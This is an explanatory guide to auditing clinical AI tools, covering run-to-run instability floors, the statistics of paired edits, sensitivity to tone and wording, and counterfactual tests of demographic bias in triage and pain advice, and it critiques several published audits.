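The flip rate is the share of paired cases in which the recommendation differs between the two versions. To interpret it, an auditor also needs the instability floor, which is the share of repeated runs that differ on the same input. A model's answers vary from run to run, so if the advice differs in 9% of cases after an edit, some or all of those differences might have occurred without it.

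In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the floor for AI agents working through sixteen invented cases. In each run, the agent made six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient, prescribe an opioid or make a referral. The team ran every case ten times on the main model with identical wording. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and the floor for a decision is the share of pairs in which that decision differs. If seven runs recommend a referral and three don't, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs differ, so the floor is 47%.

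The main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, disagreed with itself in 374 of 4,320 pairs of runs, or 8.7%. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so the disagreements came from the other 21. The rate was only 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so the model may have interpreted a vague question in different ways. An auditor who finds a high rate of self-disagreement should first check that the question is clear.

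| Model | Instability floor | Least stable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | Controlled-drug caution |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | Controlled-drug caution |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | Controlled-drug caution |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | Triage urgency |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | Triage urgency |
| Phi-3 mini | 23.7% | Referral |

The lowest and highest floors belong to the two smallest models whose size is public, so an auditor can't guess a tool's floor from its size. (The software that ran the two Claude models reported their names, but the team could not confirm them or see the models' settings.)

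Sixteen cases are also too few to estimate the floor for a single decision precisely. In an earlier run on four cases, the main model's overall floor had been 13.6%, and two of the six decisions had seemed never to change.

### Lowering the floor

Setting the temperature to zero eliminated the disagreement in three of the four models the team ran on its own computer. In the fourth, Phi-3 mini, it cut the disagreement rate from 23.8% to 2.7% on the cases with complete results. Another model, which the team used through a commercial service, still gave different answers in 2.3% of pairs at temperature zero. A hospital that buys access to a model over the internet should therefore expect some instability at any temperature setting.

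Taking a majority vote also lowers the floor, which fell from 8.7% to 5.3% when the team grouped Claude Haiku 4.5's runs in fives and compared the majority decisions. Voting helps little when the model is split about evenly between two decisions, because the majority is then also close to random.

The auditor should test the model with the settings that staff will use, even if other settings would give steadier results. At temperature zero, a model always gives its most likely answer. In a yes-or-no decision, an edit that raises the chance of "yes" from 49% to 51% would then change the answer every time, while an edit that raises it from 60% to 90% would never change it. If the hospital's tool runs at a higher temperature, the first edit would barely affect how often users get a "yes", but the second would make it much more common.

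### Why a flip rate can hide a real effect

It is tempting to subtract the floor from the flip rate and treat the remainder as the effect of the edit. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this fails. Let p be the chance that the model recommends a scan on the first version of a case, and q the chance on the second. If the auditor runs each version once, the two answers differ when the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

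Expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two runs of the first version differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is its floor. The floor of the second version is 2q(1 − q). With a little algebra, the expected flip rate becomes:

Expected flip rate = ½ × (first floor + second floor) + (q − p)²

If the edit has no effect, p equals q and the expected flip rate equals the floor. If it has an effect, the expected flip rate exceeds the floor by only the square of the difference between p and q, which is tiny unless the difference is large.

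Suppose an edit raises the chance of a scan from 0.5 to 0.6. The floor, which is how often two runs of the same version disagree, is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% for the first version and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% for the second. The expected flip rate between the versions is the average of the two floors, 49%, plus the square of the effect, 0.1² = 1%, for a total of 50%. This equals the first version's floor, so an auditor who had measured only that floor would conclude that the edit did nothing, even though it would lead to 100 more scans among 1,000 such patients.

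The flip rate can fall below the floor. If the chance rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the floor on the first version is 48% and the expected flip rate is 46%. A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore not evidence that a tool ignores the detail. Measuring the floor on both versions corrects this, but the auditor in this example would still have to detect a difference of one percentage point.

### Counting the direction of the changes

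The effect is easier to see in the direction of the changes. Suppose the auditor runs each version once on 400 cases where the edit raises the chance of a scan from 0.5 to 0.6. On average, 120 cases will gain a scan in the edited version (400 × 0.5 × 0.6) and 80 will lose one (400 × 0.5 × 0.4). If the edit had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.6% of the time (McNemar's exact test). With 200 cases, the expected split is 60 to 40. A split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time if the edit had no effect, so an audit of that size could easily miss the effect.

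Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated such audits using the pattern of instability they had seen in Claude Haiku 4.5. When an edit raised the chance of a recommendation by about 0.1 in every case, the test detected it in 44% of simulated audits with 100 cases and 94% of those with 300. When the edit raised the chance in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test detected it in only 5% of audits, even with 300 cases, because the changes cancelled out.

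To find effects that cancel out, the auditor has to run both versions of each case many times. Ten runs of each are enough to estimate the floor across a set of cases, but not to detect a shift of 0.1 in a single case, because two sets of ten runs often differ by two or three answers by chance.

The auditor should run the two versions in random order, because the vendor may update the model halfway through. Each run should start a new conversation, and the prompts must match exactly apart from the edit being tested. In an early pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the model declined one prompt and the team sent it again with extra wording, which spoiled every comparison for the two prescribing decisions. The pilot also included a sham edit, which stated the patient's eye colour. If a sham edit changes the advice as often as the edit being tested, the changes may just be due to the different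 wording.

The auditor should report results separately for each type of recommendation, because an average over admission, referral and prescribing could hide a large effect on one of them. The auditor should also count hedged answers separately. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* gives an example in which adding a weakly related claim moved three models from "yes" to "maybe". A scoring rule that recorded only reversals from "yes" to "no" would have missed these changes.

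### What gender and tone did to triage advice

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of models and physicians on such edits. The researchers gave 800 case descriptions to four models from the GPT-4 generation and to 36 medical students, and concluded that changes in gender and tone affected the models more than the students.

That conclusion rests on a poor measure, mutual information, which describes how well the answer on one version predicts the answer on the other. It is low whenever nearly all the answers are the same, so a model that recommended tests for every patient on both versions would score zero even though its advice never changed. The models in the study recommended tests almost every time and home care almost never, so their low scores are weak evidence of instability.

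Another result from the 2025 study is more convincing. When students read an AI summary instead of the original case, they recommended home care over 30% more often and tests or other resources about 20% less often. The models' average recommendations hardly changed. A summary may leave out something important, so hospitals that show staff AI summaries should test how the summaries affect the staff's decisions as well as the model's.

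The larger 2026 study by Gourabathina and colleagues collected 7,356 sets of answers from ten practising physicians and more than 226,000 responses from five models. For each case, the answers covered whether the patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, and needed a test, referral or other resource. Three physicians read each original case, and their majority vote served as the correct answer.

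On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with that vote 91.7% of the time, and the physicians did 90.5% of the time. Tone affected GPT-4o more than gender did. Its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the patient's message became more colourful, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9 points. The physicians' accuracy also fell by about 5 points on the same two sets of messages, so some of the colourful edits may have changed the meaning.

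### Whether the scoring favours the physicians

The three physicians had voted on the correct answers to the original cases, which raised their own scores. On a yes-or-no question, at most one of the three could be in the minority, so their average score could not have been below 67%. A physician without a vote would probably have scored lower, so GPT-4o's small lead understates how well it did. The physicians' 90.5% score is also uncertain, because it implies that they split on more than a quarter of the questions, which does not fit the 92.7% agreement that the paper reports elsewhere.

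The effect on measured sensitivity is the opposite. Different physicians read the edited versions, and their votes had not counted towards the correct answers, so their scores would have been lower even if the edits had done nothing. Suppose every physician independently gives the usual answer 90% of the time. The three voters would match their own majority 91% of the time, but a newcomer would match it only 88% of the time. The physicians' accuracy fell by about 2 points after the gender edits, which is no more than this scoring problem could produce alone. The comparison therefore makes physicians look more sensitive than they are, so this objection doesn't undermine the finding that most of the models were more sensitive than physicians.

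Gourabathina and colleagues did not report an instability floor, but they took the majority answer from three runs at low or zero temperature, which should have kept it small. Random instability also wouldn't explain the drops in accuracy, because it would affect both versions.

### When the physicians' majority stayed the same

The team then repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same on both versions. This left out 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the edit and the question. The last column of the table shows the average change in accuracy across all four edits.

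| | Accuracy on original cases | Change when physicians' majority was stable |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 points |

The team selected the cases in which the physicians' majority didn't change, so the physicians' figure isn't evidence that they are steady. Among the models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B were almost equally accurate on the original cases, but Qwen lost nearly four times as much accuracy after the edits. A hospital that chose a tool by stability alone would have picked MedGemma-27B, which was the steadiest model but also the least accurate.

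This analysis makes it less likely that an edit changed the medical facts, but doesn't rule it out. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that two versions can lead to the same yes-or-no answer without being clinically equivalent. The models also recommended more care in some cases and less in others. When a patient with stomach pain sounded less certain, all five models began to recommend a test or other resource that the physicians thought unnecessary. When a cancer patient with a week of painful swallowing sounded less certain, four of the five stopped recommending both a visit and tests. The second change is more dangerous, although in that message the rewrite had also made the symptom sound milder.

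The gender swap also helped to explain an apparent bias. On the question of whether the patient needed a visit, MedGemma-27B was 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men. After the swap, which presented the same women as men, it was still 5.5 points less accurate on their cases. Much of the gap therefore probably came from the cases themselves. (A later section compares advice across other patient groups.)

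All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so these figures can't show how sensitive a tool bought in late 2026 would be. The evidence on word order comes from even older models. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports that changes in sentence structure lowered accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%, but it tested GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, a small language model that predates ChatGPT.

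### Changing the right answer

In the second test, the auditor edits a fact that matters, and the panel writes a new reference standard for the edited case before anyone runs the tool on it. The auditor reports the share of pairs in which the tool met both standards. A change in the advice isn't enough, because the tool could respond to the new result by replacing nitrofurantoin with another drug unsuitable for failing kidneys.

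Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a version of this test on exam questions. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" and asked a clinician to confirm that this was now the correct answer. They started with 100 questions and used 68 in the test. All six models did worse on the edited questions. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, and from 81% to 43% for Llama-3.3-70B.

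Bedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had been matching familiar patterns. A model that had worked out the answer should have noticed that it was missing and rejected the other options. This test is fairer than the similar one by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, because the new option is the correct answer. But a model might also avoid "None of the other answers" because it is rarely correct in exams, and human test-takers may do the same. The result shows that high exam scores depended partly on the format, but not how often the models would fail with patients, because real cases don't come with a list of possible answers.

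Newer models may depend less on the answer options. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* compared scores on questions with and without them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.7% with options and 88.9% without, while DeepSeek R1 scored 86.4% and 80.9%. Neither fall was statistically significant. Bedi's test replaces the right option instead of removing them all, so these results don't show that Gemini 3 Pro would pass it.

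### Removing the evidence

A tool that lacks the evidence for a diagnosis should ask for it or become much less confident. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, March 2026) tested this with 58 microscope images of breast tissue. Six models labelled each image as cancerous or benign and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The models then did the same with only a mask, a two-tone picture marking the positions of some of the cell nuclei. The mask shows none of the colour, texture or surrounding tissue that a pathologist would use.

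Average accuracy fell from 69.4% with the image to 49.6% with the mask, below the 55.2% that labelling everything benign would have achieved. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 50.3%, although it may have seen these images in training, because they have been public since 2008.

Average confidence fell too, but only from 79.8 to 67.6. With the mask, the models were almost as confident when right as when wrong, so a hospital could not have used their confidence scores to decide which answers to check. The test forced the models to choose a label, and a tool that could decline to answer might have behaved better. But the models could have reported a confidence of 50, which would have matched their accuracy.

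The team also showed the models the image and the mask together. The mask showed only what was already visible in the image, so this was close to an irrelevant edit. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 2 of its 290 answers. ChatGPT 5.3 went from right to wrong on 42 answers and from wrong to right on 11. The answers came from repeated runs of the same 58 cases, and the difference was not significant when the team compared the majority answers for each case.

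A hospital can run a similar test on written cases by deleting the result that decides the diagnosis, such as the heart tracing from a case of chest pain. The panel should agree in advance on the acceptable responses, which might include asking for the tracing or giving a plan that depends on what it shows. An auditor who collects confidence scores should compare the drop in confidence with the drop in accuracy. If accuracy drops by 20 points and confidence by 12, as in the breast tissue test, the tool is more overconfident on incomplete cases than on complete ones.

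### Why the model's own explanation is not enough

Asking a model which details it used is much quicker than comparing its answers to two versions of a message, but less reliable. The model's explanation is also generated text, and it can be plausible without describing what determined the answer. If an anxious tone leads a model to recommend a visit, its explanation may cite the patient's pain, which is mentioned in both versions.

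In the breast tissue study, the models had to choose a main reason for each label from a short list. When they were given only the mask, they chose "global structure" 49% of the time, slightly more often than with the full image. Güler and colleagues defined this as the arrangement of glands and other tissue, which the mask doesn't show. Some models may have used the term for the pattern of marks on the mask, since the list gave them few choices. The reasons partly followed the evidence, because the models cited the appearance of the nuclei in 32% of answers with the image and 8% with the mask. Even so, a reader who saw only the explanations would often have believed that the model had examined tissue that the mask didn't show.

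The quality of an explanation is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found unsound reasons behind some correct answers, and *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes a case in which partly correct reasoning led to a wrong answer. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, gave 169 radiology questions to 34 models and found no meaningful link between a response's length and whether it was right.

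Auditors can still use the tool's explanations to choose which details to change. If the tool recommends a chest scan and gives the patient's thirty years of smoking as the reason, the auditor can change the patient to someone who never smoked and run both versions repeatedly. If the tool recommends the scan much less often for the patient who never smoked, smoking history influenced the recommendation. If it recommends the scan just as often, either it didn't use the smoking history or the other findings were enough to justify the scan. A clinician can judge which is more likely by reading the case.

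## Comparing advice across patient groups

A patient's sex, race, income or language can change a tool's advice, just as an anxious tone can. This is more serious than most irrelevant edits because the same people may get worse advice every time. Auditors check for it in two ways. In a matched-pair test, they change only the patient's identity and see whether the advice changes. A real-patient comparison measures whether the advice is equally good for each group of patients who come to the hospital.

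A tool can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a triage tool recognises the crushing chest pain of a typical heart attack but not the nausea and breathlessness that some patients have instead. If those symptoms are more common in women, the tool will miss a larger share of heart attacks in women than in men, even though it would give a man with the same symptoms the same bad advice. Another tool might rate women with chest pain as less urgent than otherwise identical men, yet make no more mistakes about women overall because it assesses their other complaints more accurately.

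### Choosing the attributes

Matched-pair tests use counterfactual pairs, two versions of a case that differ in one patient attribute. Before writing the pairs, clinicians should decide, for each decision, whether the attribute ought to affect it. For example, a homeless man with an infected leg needs care as urgently as anyone else with that infection, but a plan that relies on refrigerating an antibiotic won't work for him.

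In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) held that race, language, insurance and housing should not change the urgency assigned to a child arriving at an emergency department unless they affect the severity of the illness or the history available. They analysed ambulance arrival, a recent hospital stay and concerns about safety at home separately, because each can carry clinical information. Language is a hard case even under this rule, because the history may be incomplete if the parents need an interpreter, and a nurse could reasonably be more cautious.

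Comparing advice by sex is harder still, because sex can affect the right advice for some complaints, such as lower abdominal pain. The auditors should either leave such cases out or write a separate reference standard for each version.

### Labels, names and the comparison version

The auditor can state the patient's identity ("a 45-year-old Black woman") or imply it with a name, and it makes sense to test both. Stating the identity is unambiguous, but developers may have trained the model to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race. A name is closer to what a real chart contains, but it also suggests an age, a social class and a region.

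One name per group is not enough, as Young and Matthews (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They gave models the same pain cases under two names for each combination of race and sex. On a scale of 0 to 10, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, rated the pain of the seven other groups an average of 0.13 points higher than that of a White man called Greg Baker. When the White man was called Todd Walsh, the difference was 0.01. If the test had used only Greg Baker for White men, the model would have seemed to rate everyone else's pain higher than theirs. The difference was tiny and the team did not test it formally, but many published biases are small too.

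Both versions of a case should carry a label, because comparing a labelled case with an unlabelled one can make the effect of mentioning race at all look like racial bias. Aljohani and colleagues made this kind of comparison, and for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, most of the effect came from adding any line about race. Adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed the triage level in 19.0% of cases, and adding "White" changed it in 15.9%. Both lines lowered the urgency slightly more often than they raised it, by a net 2.0 and 1.7 percentage points respectively.

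Language had a much larger effect. The line "English" lowered the urgency in 14.2% of cases and raised it in 4.8%. The line about needing an interpreter lowered it in 8.8% and raised it in 17.1%. On balance, the two lines moved urgency in opposite directions, which is hard to see from the overall rates of change (19.0% and 25.9%).

The case must also require the model to make a judgment. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated it every time. A model that copies the rating will treat every group equally, even if it would treat them differently when it had to judge the pain itself. The team replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room.

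### A worked example

Suppose a hospital tests a triage tool on 400 pairs in which the patient is a man in one version and a woman in the other. The auditors run these pairs as they would for any other edit. If the tool accepts a seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices), they use the same seed for both versions, which often reduces noise.

The tool gives different urgency levels in 36 pairs. It rates the woman as less urgent in 26 of them and the man as less urgent in the other 10.

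| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 36 ÷ 400 | 9% |
| Net difference | (26 − 10) ÷ 400 | 4 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the net difference | | 1 to 7 points |
| Exact McNemar test | 26 against 10 | p ≈ 0.011 |

The exact McNemar test asks whether the differing pairs split evenly. If each of the 36 were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 26 to 10 would be:

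p = 2 × Σ C(36, k) ÷ 2³⁶, for k from 0 to 10

C(36, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 36. The result is about 0.011, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The flip rate can't show this, because it would also be 9% if the 36 pairs split 18 to 18, as they might from instability alone. The McNemar result doesn't show which version got the right level. The tool may be under-rating women or over-rating men, so clinicians need to grade both answers in each pair against a reference standard.

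### Correcting for many comparisons

Audits often compare several groups on several decisions, and some differences will look significant by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05.

The Holm correction deals with this by testing the smallest p-value against 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. If it passes, the next smallest is tested against 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons minus one, and so on until one fails. If the hospital had made seven comparisons, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0071, so the result of 0.011 would fail. Another approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the differences an audit reports. It is more lenient when many comparisons have small p-values.

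Hospitals can avoid much of this problem by choosing one or two main comparisons in advance. Race and sex are obvious candidates, partly because anti-discrimination law covers them. The hospital in the example could report 0.011 without adjusting it if sex had been its only main comparison, chosen in advance, but not if it had picked sex out of seven comparisons afterwards.

Repeated runs don't count as extra cases. Young and Matthews ran six of their cases five times or more for each identity, but a test that treats the case as the unit has only six differences. Even if all six go the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 2⁶, or 0.031. No result from those cases could have stayed significant after a Holm correction for seven comparisons, however biased the model was.

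### Showing that a difference is small

Auditors need an equivalence test to show that a tool treats two groups alike, because a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show this. They first choose a margin, the largest difference clinicians would tolerate. The usual method then requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within that margin on both sides of zero.

Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. In another test of 400 pairs, 36 differ, split 19 to 17. The net difference is 0.5 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 3.0. The whole interval is within the margin, so the tool passes. In a test of only 100 pairs, 9 differ, split 5 to 4. The net difference is 1 point, but the interval runs from −3.9 to 5.9, so the audit can't rule out a difference larger than the margin. The McNemar test shows no significant difference in either case.

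Choosing the margin is a clinical decision. A margin of 5 points would allow a tool to rate almost 50 more women than men as less urgent for every 1,000 pairs, which may be acceptable for minor complaints but not for chest pain.

### What the main audits found

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the best-known audit of this kind in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected over 1.7 million responses about triage, testing, treatment and mental health assessment, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. For some LGBTQIA+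 groups, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income. The main differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the decision. In an earlier, smaller version of the work, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), all nine models recommended mental health assessments at significantly different rates across groups. Only two models varied significantly in triage urgency, where the significant increases were about 3%. That version compared the groups as if they contained different patients instead of pairing the versions of each case, so it may have missed some small differences. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar,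 Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a retest with 500 cases, found no improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which seemed worse on several measures.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, May 2026) reported a much larger matched-pair test of sex alone. The study built 9,346 pairs from the records of a Boston emergency department, changing the patient's sex and first name together. Five models assigned each version a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index, a standard triage scale. The net differences in this table are calculated from the paper's reported flip rates and ratios.

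| Model | Flip rate | Flips with the woman less urgent, per flip with the man less urgent | Net difference | Flip rate with identity hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 points (women less urgent) | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 points (women less urgent) | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 points (women less urgent) | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.5 points (men less urgent) | 13.5% |
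| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 1.8 points (men less urgent) | 63.5% |

For GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2, the flips were consistent with an even split.

Young and Matthews treated any flip rate above 5% as more than chance and concluded that all five models were sensitive to sex. The last column undermines that conclusion. It shows what happened when they removed the name, age and sex, which made the two versions of each case identical, so any difference in the answers must come from the model's own instability. DeepSeek and Mistral changed their answers about as often on identical text as when the patient's sex changed, and Nemotron changed its answers even more often on identical text. The comparison isn't perfect, because cases without an age may be harder to judge, but we can learn very little about bias from these three models' flip rates.

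The direction of the flips is better evidence. DeepSeek's flips went against women and men equally often when identity was hidden, but more than twice as often against women when the patient's sex and name were visible. Nemotron's ratio looks close to even only because the model produced so many random flips. Nemotron's net difference is about as large as Gemini's, but in the opposite direction.

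The averages also hide the worst results. In chest pain cases, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10. Gemini's ratio rose from 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. An auditor who finds a pattern like this after checking many subgroups should retest it on new cases.

### The paediatric and pain audits

The children's triage audit by Aljohani and colleagues, from October 2026, covers a wider range of attributes. The team created versions of 352 cases that each added one line about the patient, such as their race, insurance or housing, and told the models to ignore these details unless they directly changed clinical urgency. Across all attributes, the triage level changed in 41% of comparisons for both GPT-OSS-120B and MedGemma-27B-IT, a model with medical training. It changed in 16% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5% for a version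 of Qwen2.5-7B the team had trained on triage cases.

Random variation between runs doesn't explain these differences. Seven of the ten models gave identical answers in five repeated runs, and the team excluded one that was consistent in only 4% of cases. But a model that always gives the same answer to the same text can still change its answer when a line is added, whatever the line says. The audit didn't test for this by adding an irrelevant line, such as the child's eye colour.

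To test whether their trained model was just ignoring added lines, Aljohani and colleagues also added findings that should raise the urgency. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the trained model raised the urgency in every case and the original model in 86%. Worryingly, the trained model still lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases when they added that the child had arrived during an overnight or weekend surge. It is also uncertain how well the model's stability carries over to other hospitals, because the outside test used 245 handbook-style cases and the training data included the same number of cases of the same type, so the two sets may overlap.

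The November 2026 pain audit found much less. In its first study, Young and Matthews gave six cases to four open models. In the second, they gave the same cases to 24 configurations of 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of these also answered 50 clinician-written cases from Q-Pain, a public collection. They compared the answers for White men with those for White women and for Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. Of the 1,386 comparisons in the second study, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction for the false discovery rate across the whole study.

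The audit also tested for equivalence, so it could show that differences in pain ratings were small rather than merely undetected. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids was weaker. The first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid. In the second study, 229 of 238 differences in opioid offers were equivalent to zero within 10 points. Six differences remained significant under a less strict correction within a single configuration, and in all six a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioid offers than the White man.

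The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. On the Q-Pain cases, one model recommended the high opioid dose for the White man in 6% of responses, and another did so in 93%. Even two copies of Gemma 3 12B differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they recommended the high dose, although they ran on different software and used different prompt formats. A fairness audit of one configuration therefore doesn't cover another, even if both have the same model name.

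### Why the audits disagree

The audits reached different results partly because they asked models to decide different things. A stereotype can easily influence a vague recommendation such as a mental health assessment, while a pain rating from 0 to 10 follows closely from a description of someone with a broken leg. The answer scale can also hide a difference between patient groups. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly offer one more often to anyone else.

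The audits also differed in the patient attributes they tested and the cues they used to signal them. The audit in *Nature Medicine* included homelessness and sexual orientation, which the pain audit did not. Tonneau and colleagues, whom Young and Matthews cite, found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways across 14.8 million prompts. A result obtained with the word "Black" may therefore not hold when the cue is the name Jamal Washington.

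Models are also biased in different directions, as DeepSeek and Nemotron were. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that the same model could favour a group in one task but not in another. Qwen, for example, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often but rated women's need for pain medication lower.

Small audits can miss small effects. In his healthcare newsletter, Patel describes an audit of ten models on 1,000 pain cases, 20 times as many as Q-Pain provided. It found more or stronger opioid recommendations for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. This may not contradict the smaller audit's null result, because the six differences that remained significant after the less strict correction were also towards more treatment for Black patients. According to Patel, the models in the larger audit also rated the same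 groups as at high risk of addiction, so extra treatment for a group does not prove that a model rates its members favourably.

A null result applies only to the groups, cues, cases and configuration in the test. Young and Matthews acknowledge this limit in their own finding, which does not cover longer notes, dialect, insurance status or reasoning in free text. A null result also does not show how good the advice is.

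### Hiding the patient's identity

One remedy is to remove the name and sex before the model sees the case. The two versions in a matched-pair test then become identical, so any remaining differences in the advice are random. The main concern is whether the model loses information it needs. When Young and Matthews removed name, sex and age in EQUITRIAGE, weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with the nurses' triage levels, fell from 0.60 to 0.58 for Gemini, from 0.54 to 0.45 for DeepSeek and from 0.44 to 0.21 for Nemotron. Some of that loss probably came from removing age, which a triage nurse would need.

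Young and Matthews also tried removing only the name and sex while keeping the age. DeepSeek still had a ratio of 1.25, and they attribute the remaining bias against women to age. But the male and female versions of each case have the same age, so without the name and sex they would again be identical. Young and Matthews appear to have compared each version with its original instead of comparing the two versions with each other. The 1.25 therefore can't measure how the model treats a woman compared with a matched man.

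Hiding identity is less effective with a real chart, where a medication or a past operation can reveal the patient's sex. And if clinicians have described women's symptoms more vaguely than men's, removing the word "woman" will leave the vague description in place. Hiding identity can also make care worse, because a tool that doesn't know that a patient with abdominal pain is a young woman may fail to recommend a pregnancy test.

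### Instructions and step-by-step reasoning

Instructions to ignore demographics have had mixed results. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that in the *Nature Medicine* study, prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o. In EQUITRIAGE, such an instruction reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged. It raised GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate from 9.9% to 38.1%, and the model now rated men as less urgent more often than it did women, by a net 4 points.

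Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement with the nurses for all five models and raised the flip rate for four. Young and Matthews interpret the higher flip rates as greater sensitivity to sex, but some or all of the increase could be instability, since there was no test of identical cases under the same prompt. The direction of the flips is again more informative. DeepSeek's net difference against women grew from 4.4 to 8.6 points.

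Under this prompt, Gemini assigned 93% of cases to level 1, the level for patients who need resuscitation. Young and Matthews suggest that the models treated each listed risk as another reason for urgency. But the result is so extreme that it may be partly due to a software fault. The prompt numbered its steps from 1, and the software cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so it could have recorded a step number as the triage level when an answer ended too soon.

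These results may not apply to models trained to reason before answering. In the pain audit, turning reasoning on changed the average pain rating and the number of opioid offers in several models, but it rarely changed the differences between groups. A hospital that changes its prompt or reasoning setting should repeat the matched-pair test and include some identical pairs to measure the noise.

### Testing the advice on real patients

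A real-patient comparison starts with recent cases from each group, in the words that patients and staff used. The auditors sample cases at random within each group, taking extra cases from small groups. They grade the tool's advice against the written reference standard and compare the rates of failures, omissions and severe errors between groups. Graders should not see the patient's group unless it matters to the decision.

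Comparing answers for separate groups of patients takes more cases than a matched-pair test, because the patients also differ in other ways, which adds variation to the results. Suppose the tool fails on 25% of answers for patients who speak English and 35% for those who need an interpreter. Auditors would need about 330 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Most hospitals can review that many cases for only one or two comparisons.

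If the auditors find a gap, they should check whether one group had harder cases by comparing patients with similar complaints and severity. They can then change the group label on the same cases. If the gap disappears, the model was probably reacting to the label. If it remains, as most of MedGemma's did in the earlier study of triage messages, the cause is more likely to be the cases themselves or how well the model handles them. A gap caused by harder cases still matters, because those patients are getting worse advice.

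The reference standard must not simply repeat past care. Young and Matthews cite an emergency department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar. A tool graded against those decisions would score best by copying the disparity. Triage levels have the same weakness. Guerra-Adames and colleagues examined more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux and found that identical cases received a less urgent level about 2.1% more often when the patient was presented as female.

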